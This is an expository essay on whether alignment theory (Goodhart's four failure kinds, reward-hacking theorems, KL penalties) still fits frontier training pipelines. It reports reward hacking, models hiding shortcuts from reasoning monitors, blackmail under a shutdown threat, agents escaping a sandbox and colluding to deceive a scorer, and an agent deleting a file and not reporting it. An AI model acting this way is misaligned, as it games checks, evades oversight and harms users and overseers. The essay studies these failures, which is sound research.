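# Whether theoretical alignment results survive changes in how frontier models are trained

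## How frontier training changed, and what it means for a theorem to survive

AI alignment is the field that tries to make AI systems act as their designers and users intend. Much of its work is experimental, but it also has a body of theory, including classifications of the ways a measurable target can go wrong, theorems about when capable agents seek power, bounds on how a model behaves on unseen data, and guarantees for systems that learn what people want. Researchers wrote much of this theory with a particular way of training in mind. Laboratories have since changed the *training pipeline*, the sequence of stages that turns an untrained network into a deployed model, several times. A theorem stays true through these changes, but whether it still describes the models laboratories build depends on what it assumes and how those models are trained.

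### The basic terms

Suppose a model writes computer programs and earns a reward when a program passes its unit tests, which run the program on known inputs and check its outputs against the right answers. The task might be to find the cheapest delivery route through a list of towns, with ten such lists as the tests.

The model is the *policy*, the rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. The designers want a program that finds cheap routes for any list of towns, and the *true reward* would measure how well it does this. They have no way to compute that score, so training optimises the test result instead, which is the *proxy reward*. The two rewards diverge if the model writes a program that contains only a table of the ten expected answers, which passes every test but can't find a route for any other list of towns.

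Some tasks have no tests. If the model must explain its program to a beginner, the designers can ask people to compare pairs of explanations, then train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict which one people prefer. The reward model's score is also a proxy.

There are two common ways to put a proxy to work. In *best-of-n sampling* the designers draw n programs and keep the one with the highest score, without changing the model. In reinforcement learning (RL) they adjust the model's parameters so that high-scoring programs become more probable. Either way the distribution of outputs moves, and *KL divergence* measures how far:

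$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the trained policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy it started from. If the starting model writes the lookup table once in a thousand attempts and the trained model writes it every time, the policy has moved by at least ln 1000, or about 6.9 nats.

Theorists usually describe this as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states, actions, probabilities of passing from one state to another, and rewards. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) gives the usual version for language models. The state is the prompt plus the response so far, an action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a whole response is one episode. In the example, each action adds a token to the code, and the reward arrives when the tests run.

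### From games to human preferences

AlphaZero is a clean example of reinforcement learning from scratch. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) started a network from random parameters and gave it only the rules of chess, shogi or Go. All the training data came from games the program played against itself. Each game ended in a score of −1, 0 or +1, and the network was trained to predict that score and to imitate the moves its own search had favoured. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a champion program, after four hours of training. Winning was exactly what the designers wanted, so the proxy reward and the true reward were the same. Training also did nothing to keep the policy close to its starting point, since random play was not worth preserving.

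By 2022 every part of that had changed. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described InstructGPT, which OpenAI built from GPT-3, a model already pretrained on internet text. This is RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it ran in three steps:

- Labelers (a team of about 40 contractors) wrote examples of good responses, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
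- Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt, over some 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting comparisons.
- The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model, with the reward model's output as the reward.

The reward now came from a model trained to predict human preferences. It predicted the choices of the labelers who supplied its training data 72.4% of the time, and those of labelers whose data it was not trained on 69.6% of the time. Labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time, so the reward model predicted a labeler's choices about as well as a second labeler would. The method worked well by its own measure, human preference. People preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

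The third step also penalized the policy $\pi$ for moving away from the fine-tuned model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Ouyang and colleagues subtracted $\beta \log(\pi(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ from the reward for each response, where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Averaged over the policy's responses, the penalty is $\beta$ times the policy's KL divergence from the fine-tuned model. They said the penalty was meant to mitigate *overoptimization*, where pushing the proxy higher makes the true reward fall.

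A less obvious change was in how training episodes unfold over time. InstructGPT was trained in a "bandit" environment, where each episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward. One can still model the response as a Markov decision process in which each token is a step, but the environment does nothing between tokens, whereas AlphaZero's opponent replied to every move.

Direct preference methods, from 2023, removed the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective that RLHF already used, reward minus $\beta$ times KL divergence. Its exact solution was known:

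$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x) \cdot \frac{e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The optimal policy multiplies each starting probability by an exponential of the reward, then rescales by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. In the coding example, the result depends strongly on $\beta$. Suppose the task is so hard that the starting model never solves it honestly. It writes the lookup table once in a thousand attempts and fails otherwise, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. The optimal policy then writes the lookup table 0.7% of the time at $\beta = 0.5$ and 96% of the time at $\beta = 0.1$.

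$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the formula can be turned round to express the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues then used the Bradley–Terry model of preference, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between two hidden scores. In a difference the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that trains the policy directly on pairs of a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, with $\sigma$ the logistic function:

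$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) still trains a pretrained model and still ties it to the starting policy through $\beta$. But it learns from a fixed set of comparisons, whereas RLHF draws new responses from the policy as it trains.

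### Checked answers

In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published a system that looks much more like the running example. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how it first trained a model, R1-Zero, on mathematics, code and logic problems using RL with verifiable rewards, in which rules replace the reward model. A checker compared the final answer with a known one, or ran the program against predefined test cases. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and each counted as good or bad relative to the group's average. Accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

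DeepSeek avoided neural reward models for these tasks because it had seen policies exploit them during large-scale training, a problem known as reward hacking. But R1 also had to be pleasant to talk to, so DeepSeek trained a helpfulness reward model on 66,000 comparisons, judged by an earlier DeepSeek model rather than by people. It used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final RL stage, after finding that longer exposure could lead to reward hacking.

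The limit on how far the policy could move from the reference model nearly disappeared. R1-Zero's KL coefficient was 0.001, and DeepSeek replaced the reference model with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the reference kept moving with the policy over 10,400 steps. With a coefficient that small, the optimal policy in the example above writes the lookup table almost every time.

A rule-based check is more objective than a reward model, but it is still a proxy for the true reward. A program can pass all ten of its test cases and still fail on other inputs. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two methods by where human influence enters. With verifiable rewards, it enters through the answer or test suite attached to each task, whereas with a reward model it enters through a reusable judge that must score responses no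 one has looked at.

### Agents, model judges and alignment data

The pipelines of 2025 and 2026 added long tasks. *GLM-5* (2026) reports more than 10,000 checkable environments for software engineering, terminal work and multi-step search. *Kimi K3* (2026) describes RL on agent tasks up to a million tokens long, with sandboxes whose state persists. A coding model in such training reads files, runs commands and retries after errors, and its earlier actions constrain what it can do later. Yang and colleagues treat the single-response setting as the special case with a horizon of one step. They add that an agent at a computer usually sees only part of the state, which makes the problem a *partially observable* Markov decision process. InstructGPT's training had reduced sequential decision-making to one response, but these pipelines restore it, so an assumption that failed in 2022 can hold again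 in 2026. The learner, however, is now a pretrained language model instead of a blank network.

The source of reward shifted again. Many of the new tasks have no answer key, and developers increasingly have a language model grade the work. *Kimi K2* (2025) was an early case, combining verifiable rewards with a rubric that the model applied to its own outputs. GLM-5's developers mixed fixed rules, learned reward models and written judgments by language models. They consider learned reward models steadier in their scores than language-model judges but easier to exploit. For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped scalar reward models and had the policy grade hard-to-verify work against rubrics, training it to write and to judge at the same time. In *Post-Training Agents for Long-Document Reasoning* (2026), the judge is a separate model, GPT-5.4 Mini, which checks every criterion in a weighted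 list. Theory that treats the proxy as a fixed function does not readily fit DeepSeek-V4, because there the proxy changes as the policy does.

The KL penalty that kept InstructGPT's policy near its starting point is also no longer standard. GLM-5's developers removed it from their reasoning stage to speed up learning. DeepSeek-V4 still uses KL divergence, but to pull the policy towards teacher models. DeepSeek trained more than ten specialist models, then had one student minimise its divergence from all of them on text that the student itself wrote.

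The last change is in the data used before RL begins. *Mid-training* is a stage between general pretraining and later fine-tuning, in which developers train the model on large amounts of selected material. GLM-5's mid-training data included about 160 billion tokens of software issues and the code changes that resolved them. Some laboratories have also tried adding alignment material at this stage. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on synthetic documents about their specification, the text that sets out how they should behave. They found that two models given identical alignment training afterwards could adopt different values if their documents described different specifications.

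*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the alignment data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models was mostly ordinary chat, with no tool use. In a fictional scenario where they had tools and were threatened with shutdown, the models sometimes blackmailed an engineer. Kutasov and colleagues concluded that where the safety training had gaps, the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. In one experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants the model to have) and stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from this kind of training lasted through later RL.

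Two months earlier, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* had reported a contrasting result. OpenAI trained a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs choose the aligned action, then ran RL with verifiable rewards. The documents made a difference on multiple-choice questions close to their content, but not on realistic agent tasks, where models that had read about misbehaving AIs did about as well. The two results don't flatly contradict each other, because OpenAI used a different kind of document and deliberately left out all safety training afterwards, while Anthropic's models also had other alignment training. Still, how much of a starting policy's character survives heavy RL is unsettled, and any theory that reasons from the starting policy inherits that uncertainty.

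### What outsiders can know

Most of this detail comes from companies that release their models' weights with technical reports. The leading closed laboratories publish much less. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found that companies were least transparent about their training data, their training compute, and what happens to their models after release. For closed models, the evidence is mainly system cards (the safety and capability documents that accompany a release) and posts on laboratories' research blogs.

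Such sources leave basic facts open. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) state in *Claude's Constitution* that the document plays a crucial role in training, but they do not lay out the full procedure. In the online discussion *Claude is now alignment pretrained*, a commenter who had worked through Anthropic's posts could not tell whether the synthetic documents were used in mid-training or in the first step of post-training. Anthropic releases no base model, so outsiders cannot compare one with the finished model. Reports on open models are an imperfect substitute because the best open models trail the best closed ones; Kimi K3's developers placed theirs behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5's reasoning stage is documented as having no KL penalty, but it would be a guess to say the same of OpenAI's or Anthropic's.

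### Three senses of surviving

A theoretical result can survive a change in training in three senses. The first is that its assumptions still hold, for example that the recipe has a fixed proxy or a penalty for drift. The second is that its conclusion still matches what people observe, whether or not the assumptions hold. The third is that model developers use it to design a method or set a number. Checking the first takes a published recipe, the second an experiment, and the third a developer's account of a decision. Results often survive in one sense but not another.

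The formula behind DPO went from exact solution to practical training method in a single paper, although its assumptions are idealised. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that one hidden score explains every preference, but forty labelers with different tastes may not share one. The formula also does not apply to GLM-5's reasoning stage, which removes the penalty. This makes the penalty's weight, $\beta$, zero, and the formula divides by $\beta$.

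In classical learning theory, by contrast, a conclusion has held up even though the assumption behind it fails. The theory assumes that training examples are drawn independently from a single distribution. *Beyond the Black Box* (Gan, Ren et al., 2026) points out that web text doesn't meet this assumption, but also credits the theory with the basic justification for training on larger datasets, which has continued to work.

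A theorem's assumptions can also hold for a model even when the theorem tells us little about it. Any text generator fits the definition of a Markov decision process, so a theorem about such processes formally covers InstructGPT. But if the theorem is about how an agent keeps its options open over a long future, it implies almost nothing about InstructGPT, because each training episode is a single response.

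A laboratory can act as a theory recommends without having used the theory. Theorists had reason to warn against optimising hard on a learned proxy, and DeepSeek avoided doing so for R1's reasoning tasks, but it cited its own experience in training. That experience supports the theory's conclusion but is not evidence that anyone consulted the theory. Secrecy makes survival in this third sense the hardest to judge, because a laboratory could rely on a result internally and never mention it. A published recipe that breaks one of a result's assumptions is much firmer evidence against its survival than a missing citation.

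## The four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is often stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". A program that passes its unit tests by looking up the expected answers in a table is an example. The economist Charles Goodhart made the original remark about monetary policy in 1975, saying that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control.

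Goodhart's law doesn't explain why measures fail, and they fail for several reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four kinds of failure: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. In its simple setup, a goal gives each possible state a true value, and a measure gives each state a score. A "regulator" who can't see the true values keeps only the states whose score clears some threshold.

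The taxonomy does not depend on neural networks or reinforcement learning, so changes in the training pipeline have barely affected it. Manheim and Garrabrant had economic regulation and public policy in mind as well as AI. What they call the goal is the true reward, the measure is the proxy, and best-of-n sampling closely resembles selection by threshold. The setup fits less well when a model grades its own work in training, as DeepSeek-V4 did, because Manheim and Garrabrant treat the measure as fixed.

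### Regressional failure

If a measure equals the goal plus random error, choosing the highest scores selects for both the goal and the error. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest candidate is unlikely to be the best.

Reward models have the same problem. InstructGPT's reward model often mispredicted its own labelers' choices, so its scores contained considerable error. If a developer samples 16 explanations and keeps the one with the highest score, that explanation is probably better than average, but its score is probably too high.

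We can calculate how much a high proxy score overstates the true value on average. Let $X$ be the true value of a randomly drawn response, normally distributed with mean $\mu$. Let $Z$ be the error, which is independent of $X$ and normally distributed with mean zero. The proxy score is $M = X + Z$, and we want the expected true value of a response with score $m$.

Define $k$ as the covariance of $X$ and $M$ divided by the variance of $M$. Because $X$ and $Z$ are independent, the covariance of $X$ with $X + Z$ is just $\text{Var}(X)$, and the variance of $M$ is $\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)$. So

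$$k = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}$$

Now consider the quantity $X - kM$. Its covariance with $M$ is $\text{Cov}(X, M) - k\,\text{Var}(M)$, which is zero by the choice of $k$. For jointly normal variables, zero covariance means independence, so learning the score gives no information about $X - kM$. Its expected value stays at $(1-k)\mu$ whatever $m$ turns out to be. Adding $km$ back gives

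$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid M = m] - \mu = \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}\,(m - \mu)$$

The expected true gain is the proxy gain multiplied by $k$. If the true values and the errors have equal variance, $k$ is one half, so a response that scores 2 above the mean has an expected true value 1 above the mean, and the remaining 1 is expected error. If the errors have three times the variance of the true values, $k$ is one quarter and the expected true gain is 0.5.

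Harder selection widens the gap, but the true reward keeps rising. With both variances equal to 1, the best of 16 responses has an average proxy score about 2.5 above the mean and an expected true gain of 1.25. For the best of 1,000, the figures are about 4.6 and 2.3. A developer who treats the proxy gain as the true gain therefore overestimates it by about 1.25 in the first case and 2.3 in the second.

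In this model, a higher score always means a higher expected true value, because $k$ is a ratio of variances that is positive whenever responses differ in true value at all. A high-scoring response can still be worse than average. With both variances at 1, the chance of this is about 8% for a response that scores 2 above the mean. But regressional failure alone can't make the true reward fall on average, so it can't produce overoptimization. If a laboratory sees the true reward go down as the proxy goes up, either something else is causing the drop or the errors don't fit the model.

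*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that long-tailed errors can make further optimisation harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption of independence.

Manheim and Garrabrant consider regressional failure unavoidable, since every inexact measure has some error. *Embedded Agency* treats it as the easiest kind to beat because you can "just use Bayes", which here means shrinking each score by $k$ before believing it. Shrinking every score by the same factor corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which response wins. The choice changes only when the developer knows that some scores are noisier than others.

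### Extremal failure

A relationship between measure and goal may hold across the ordinary range of cases and break down outside it. Optimisation moves outside it.

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this happens. In the first, the regulator fits a model that is too simple, such as a straight line where the true relationship curves. The curvature is too small to notice in the observed range but becomes large beyond it. In the second, the regulator's model is right for the observed range, but the relationship is different outside it. Their example is an instrument that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, so its readings track wind damage well except in severe storms.

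Suppose a language model writes explanations, and readers' average rating of an explanation with $a$ analogies is $6a - a^2$, which peaks at three analogies. The reward model's training data includes only explanations with zero, one or two analogies, which readers rate 0, 5 and 8. A reward model that fits a straight line to these ratings adds about 4 points per analogy, so reinforcement learning rewards the language model for adding more. An explanation with eight analogies gets a proxy score of about 32 but a true rating of −16.

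In extremal failure the true reward does fall, and a developer watching only the proxy gets no warning. According to *Embedded Agency*, this failure is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour changes sharply as a system scales up. The paper also suggests that "typical" outputs avoid the problem, and a KL penalty works on the same principle by keeping a model's outputs close to those of a reference model. GLM-5's reasoning stage had no such penalty, but its rewards came largely from automatic checks. Such checks are less exposed to extremal failure because, unlike a reward model, they don't extrapolate from a limited sample of human judgments.

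### Causal failure

In causal failure, the regulator acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, and the action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's plainest example is a teacher who changes students' grades, which raises the grades without teaching the students anything.

A less blatant version involves a shared cause. Students' scores on two tests correlate partly because some students are better at taking tests. If a teacher drills everyone in test-taking, scores on both may rise, but one score will predict the other less well. These failures can happen without any mistaken belief. For example, a company with a perfect map of wind speeds can make the map inaccurate by building so many windmills that they slow the wind.

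*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applied the four kinds to reward models and gives answer length as an example for language models. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a reward model may learn to favour length, and the policy then writes longer answers that are no better.

This failure differs from regressional failure in what the optimiser does. Best-of-n sampling is clearly selection, because it chooses among existing answers, whereas making answers longer is intervention. Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because it selects high-scoring samples and then uses them to change what the model will write next.

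### Adversarial failure

The fourth kind involves a second agent with its own goals. In one version, the agent knows which measure the regulator will use and acts so that this choice serves its goals. In the other, the regulator rewards the measure, and the agent produces more of it than the regulator intended. The standard example, which may be a legend, is from colonial India, where the British authorities offered a reward for dead cobras. People bred cobras to kill, and the country ended up with more cobras than before.

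*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a language-model case from July 2026. OpenAI agents working on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, escaped their offline sandbox and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 1,200 agents, each meant to be isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the benchmark's automatic scorer. Four years earlier, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* had excluded adversarial failure because its models were not capable enough to produce it.

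Adversarial Goodhart is the only one of the four kinds defined by who causes the failure and why. According to Manheim and Garrabrant, an adversarial agent does its damage through the other three mechanisms, by exploiting the error in a measure, pushing the measure into an extreme range, or intervening on its causes. This makes the category hard to apply when it isn't clear whether a model counts as an agent.

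### A penalty that reached the reasoning

Current models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs that a model is taking a shortcut instead of doing the task. This check works only if the reasoning reflects what the model goes on to do.

In October 2026 Google published a case in which training damaged the measure itself. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the figures don't describe Argon itself.

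Over the course of training:

- hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent
- features of the solutions that go with reward hacking became 26% more frequent
- the share of reward hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, the model's talk of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in such talk in the other run.

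The 61% figure probably overstates the change in behaviour. If the number of hacks grew by the same 26% as the features that indicate hacking, silent hacks roughly quadrupled, while openly discussed hacks fell by only about a tenth. Most of the 61% would then reflect less talk about hacking rather than fewer open hacks. This estimate is rough because the features don't measure hacking directly.

Of the four kinds, causal failure fits best. Before the penalty, a plan to take a shortcut tended to produce both the shortcut and some words about it. The penalty acted on the words. This closely resembles Manheim and Garrabrant's example of the teacher who changes the grades. In a footnote, they classify that example as causal if the teacher is the regulator, and as adversarial if the teacher is an agent whom someone else is regulating.

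The label depends on what the model is. If the model is only the thing that training adjusts, this is a causal failure, because Google's training process distorted its own measure. If the model has learned to hide its shortcuts from whoever reads its reasoning, this is a cobra effect. Both labels can be right at once, since Manheim and Garrabrant describe the ordinary cobra effect as a form of causal failure.

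The results also fit a regressional reading. At the start, 11.2% of hacks were silent, and a penalty on the wording would tend to miss them. Reinforcement learning makes whatever escapes a penalty more common, so training could spread silent hacks by selecting for the penalty's errors, without any concealment in the ordinary sense. The rise in hacking features doesn't show which reading is right, because a reward for passing the task can encourage shortcuts with or without a penalty.

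The published percentages are compatible with both readings, but an experiment could help distinguish them. Researchers could tell the trained model, in some trials only, that someone will read its reasoning. If silent hacking increases in those trials, the model is responding to being watched, which favours the adversarial reading. If it doesn't, simple selection becomes more plausible.

Dragan and Popa gave the run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. That remedy makes sense under any of the three readings, so Google could adopt it without deciding between them. It would not be enough against a model that already hides its intentions for reasons of its own.

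### How often models cheat

The classification describes how a measure can fail but not how often, and the rate can differ widely between models. For its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan ran 20 models as agents on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and recorded the share of runs in which each model cheated. The lowest rate was 0.8%, for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Faisal reports that the highest was 62.8%, for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

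The individual estimates are imprecise. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%, so its exact rank means little. But that imprecision is too small to explain a gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. Rates also differ widely within single companies. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1%, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5.

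All of these models faced the same scenarios, which allowed the same regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. Knowing the classification would not have helped anyone predict that one model would cheat almost 80 times as often as another. The difference must come from how the developers trained the models, and they publish little about that.

The rate for a single model isn't fixed either. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on six frontier models, using agents that shared a record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and the agents knew that passing the visible tests was enough, 33% cheated, compared with 94% of agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted. The effect carried over to a different problem with an empty record, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat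 cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. The opportunity to cheat and the kind of failure were much the same in each condition.

Measured rates also depend on what the tester counts. Gray Swan includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses a language model to find such actions, and because the model can miss some, AISI treats its rates as lower bounds.

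A theory that predicted rates would need to include the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) attempts such a theory by introducing a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more common during reinforcement learning. Its contributors, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, say qualitative arguments currently dominate discussion of the question.

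### Whether the scheme forbids anything

The classification may have survived every change in training because no change could have contradicted it. Any failure of a measure will fit at least one of the four kinds, and the Google run fits three. Its survival is therefore only weak evidence in its favor.

The categories also overlap, because three of them concern statistics or causes and the fourth concerns motives. Whether regressional failure belongs under Goodhart's law is debatable. Goodhart wrote about regularities that collapse, but in the normal model the measure keeps working and only overstates the goal by a constant proportion.

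The best defense of classifying Goodhart failures into four kinds is that it helps people choose a remedy, even if it doesn't predict failures. Each kind needs a different remedy, and the wrong one can do nothing or make the problem worse. Doctors distinguish viral from bacterial infections for a similar reason. Antibiotics work only on bacterial infections, so the distinction is useful even though it doesn't predict how many people will fall ill.

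More accurate scoring reduces regressional failure, but it won't help if the model can edit the score. Keeping the model close to its starting policy protects against extremal failure, but much less against the lookup table, because the starting model already wrote it sometimes. To fix causal failure, the developer has to change the behaviour itself rather than the measurement. A developer who misread the Google run as a case of a noisy detector might have built a more accurate detector and trained against it, which could have taught the model to hide its shortcuts more thoroughly. Adversarial failure requires security measures in addition to the other remedies, such as real isolation between agents and secret test items. Gray Swan keeps its benchmark items private so that they don't end up in training data.

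The distinctions would also make the cheating rates more informative. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, which Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of build files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. The agent did free the space, but free space was only part of what the user wanted. Tampering with a scorer is a different fault and needs a different fix, yet both count towards the same cheating rate.

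The objection is also too broad, because the small models behind the list of four do rule out some outcomes, even though the list itself doesn't. For example, independent, normally distributed error can't make the true reward fall, so a measured fall eliminates that explanation. Each such prediction depends on assumptions about the error or the range of the data, and a change in training can break those assumptions without changing the four names.

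The classification's documented users are mostly researchers. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) drew on it to study how metrics fail in real organisations, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used it to interpret experiments. Google's rule about reasoning matches what the causal diagnosis implies, but Google supported the rule with evidence from a training run. The classification has given people a vocabulary for such decisions, but there is little public evidence that it has determined any of them.

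## Theorems on when an imperfect reward can be optimised safely

Several theorems give conditions under which a particular proxy is safe to train on, which a developer can't determine just from knowing the four kinds of failure. The theorems differ mainly in their assumptions about which policies training can reach, when it stops, how strongly it keeps the policy near its starting point, and how the proxy's errors behave.

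### Proxies that never mislead

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, looked for the strongest guarantee, that raising the expected proxy reward never lowers the expected true reward, whatever path training takes. They call the two rewards *hackable* if switching from some policy to another would raise the expected proxy reward and lower the expected true reward, and *unhackable* if no such pair of policies exists.

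Their main theorem relies on expected reward being linear in the policy's *visit counts*. A visit count is how often the policy takes a given action in a given state, with later visits discounted. Expected reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count.

Suppose the coding model faces a single task, and each program it writes is an honest solution, a lookup table or a failure. Two numbers describe its policy: the probability $h$ of an honest solution and the probability $t$ of a lookup table. The true reward is 1 for an honest solution and 0 for anything else. The proxy is nearly right, but gives a lookup table 0.1. Then

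$$J_{\text{true}} = h, \qquad J_{\text{proxy}} = h + 0.1\,t$$

A policy with $h = 0.50$ and $t = 0.10$ has an expected proxy reward of 0.51. If training moves it to $h = 0.49$ and $t = 0.40$, the proxy rises to 0.53 and the true reward falls by 0.01. Cutting the lookup table's reward to 0.001 wouldn't help, because training could still lower $h$ by a tiny amount and raise $t$ by a larger one. Each reward has straight contour lines on a graph of $h$ against $t$, and unless the two sets of lines are parallel, moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other.

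Skalse and colleagues proved this for every finite Markov decision process. Over all stochastic policies, if two rewards are unhackable and neither gives every policy the same value, they must rank all policies identically. The result also holds over only the policies that score well on the proxy, or only the nearly deterministic ones, because both sets still have some volume, which leaves room for small trades like the one above.

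When the set of policies is finite, two rewards can be unhackable without being equivalent. Suppose the model could only follow one of three policies: always write an honest solution, always write a lookup table, or always fail. The true rewards are 1, 0 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 1, 0.1 and 0. No two policies are in opposite orders under the two rewards, so the rewards are unhackable. They aren't equivalent, because the lookup table scores higher than failing only under the proxy. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a proxy exists for any true reward and any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike.

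In one example, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms. If the rooms' true values are 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that values them equally is unhackable. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the first two rooms, worth 2.5 together, above cleaning the third alone.

Even an unhackable proxy can lead to a bad policy. Unit tests give the three rules 1, 1 and 0. This proxy is also unhackable, because switching from honest solutions to lookup tables doesn't raise the score. But the two score the same, so training could settle on either.

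Language models are stochastic policies, so the finite exception doesn't cover them. The theorem may not cover them either, since no network can represent every possible policy over text, and the policies it can represent may have no volume in the space of all policies. But a proxy is hackable if there is even one pair of policies where the proxy reward is higher for one and the true reward is higher for the other, and a model that can shift probability between real solutions and lookup tables has many such pairs. The result doesn't depend on the learning algorithm or the starting policy, so it still holds after the changes in training since 2022.

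The result has lasted partly because it predicts little. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that a hackable proxy is far from certain to cause hacking. In the example above, the harm was a loss of 0.01. They concluded that developers have to limit either the policies that training can reach or the amount of optimisation. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) takes an extreme form of the first option, proving a pair of rewards unhackable over only two policies, the reference policy and the best policy for the repaired proxy.

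### Stopping before the turn

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) studies how to limit optimisation, and in particular when training on a proxy reward stops helping and starts to hurt.

Suppose honest solutions pass the tests only 80% of the time, because some run too slowly, while lookup tables always pass. The proxy is now $0.8h + t$, and the true reward is still $h$. The possible policies form a triangle whose corners are always writing honest solutions, always writing lookup tables and always failing. Training starts at 10% honest solutions, 10% lookup tables and 80% failures.

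Replacing failures with both kinds of passing program raises the proxy fastest. The path follows this direction until it reaches the edge of the triangle where no failures remain, at about 37% honest solutions and 63% lookup tables. By then the true reward has risen from 0.10 to 0.37. After that, the only way to raise the proxy further is to replace honest solutions with lookup tables, which moves the path along the edge until the true reward is zero.

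In a larger problem, the triangle becomes a many-sided shape with a deterministic policy at each corner, and each reward is a direction in the same space. If the angle between the two reward directions is less than 90° (here it is 71°), the first stretch of the path improves the true reward. The path changes direction each time it reaches a boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward.

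Karwowski and colleagues derived a stopping rule from this geometry. The developer must supply an upper bound $\theta$ on the angle between the rewards. Training stops at the first step where

$$\frac{J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_{i+1}) - J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi_i)}{\|\eta_{i+1} - \eta_i\|} < \sin(\theta)\,\|R_{\text{proxy}}\|$$

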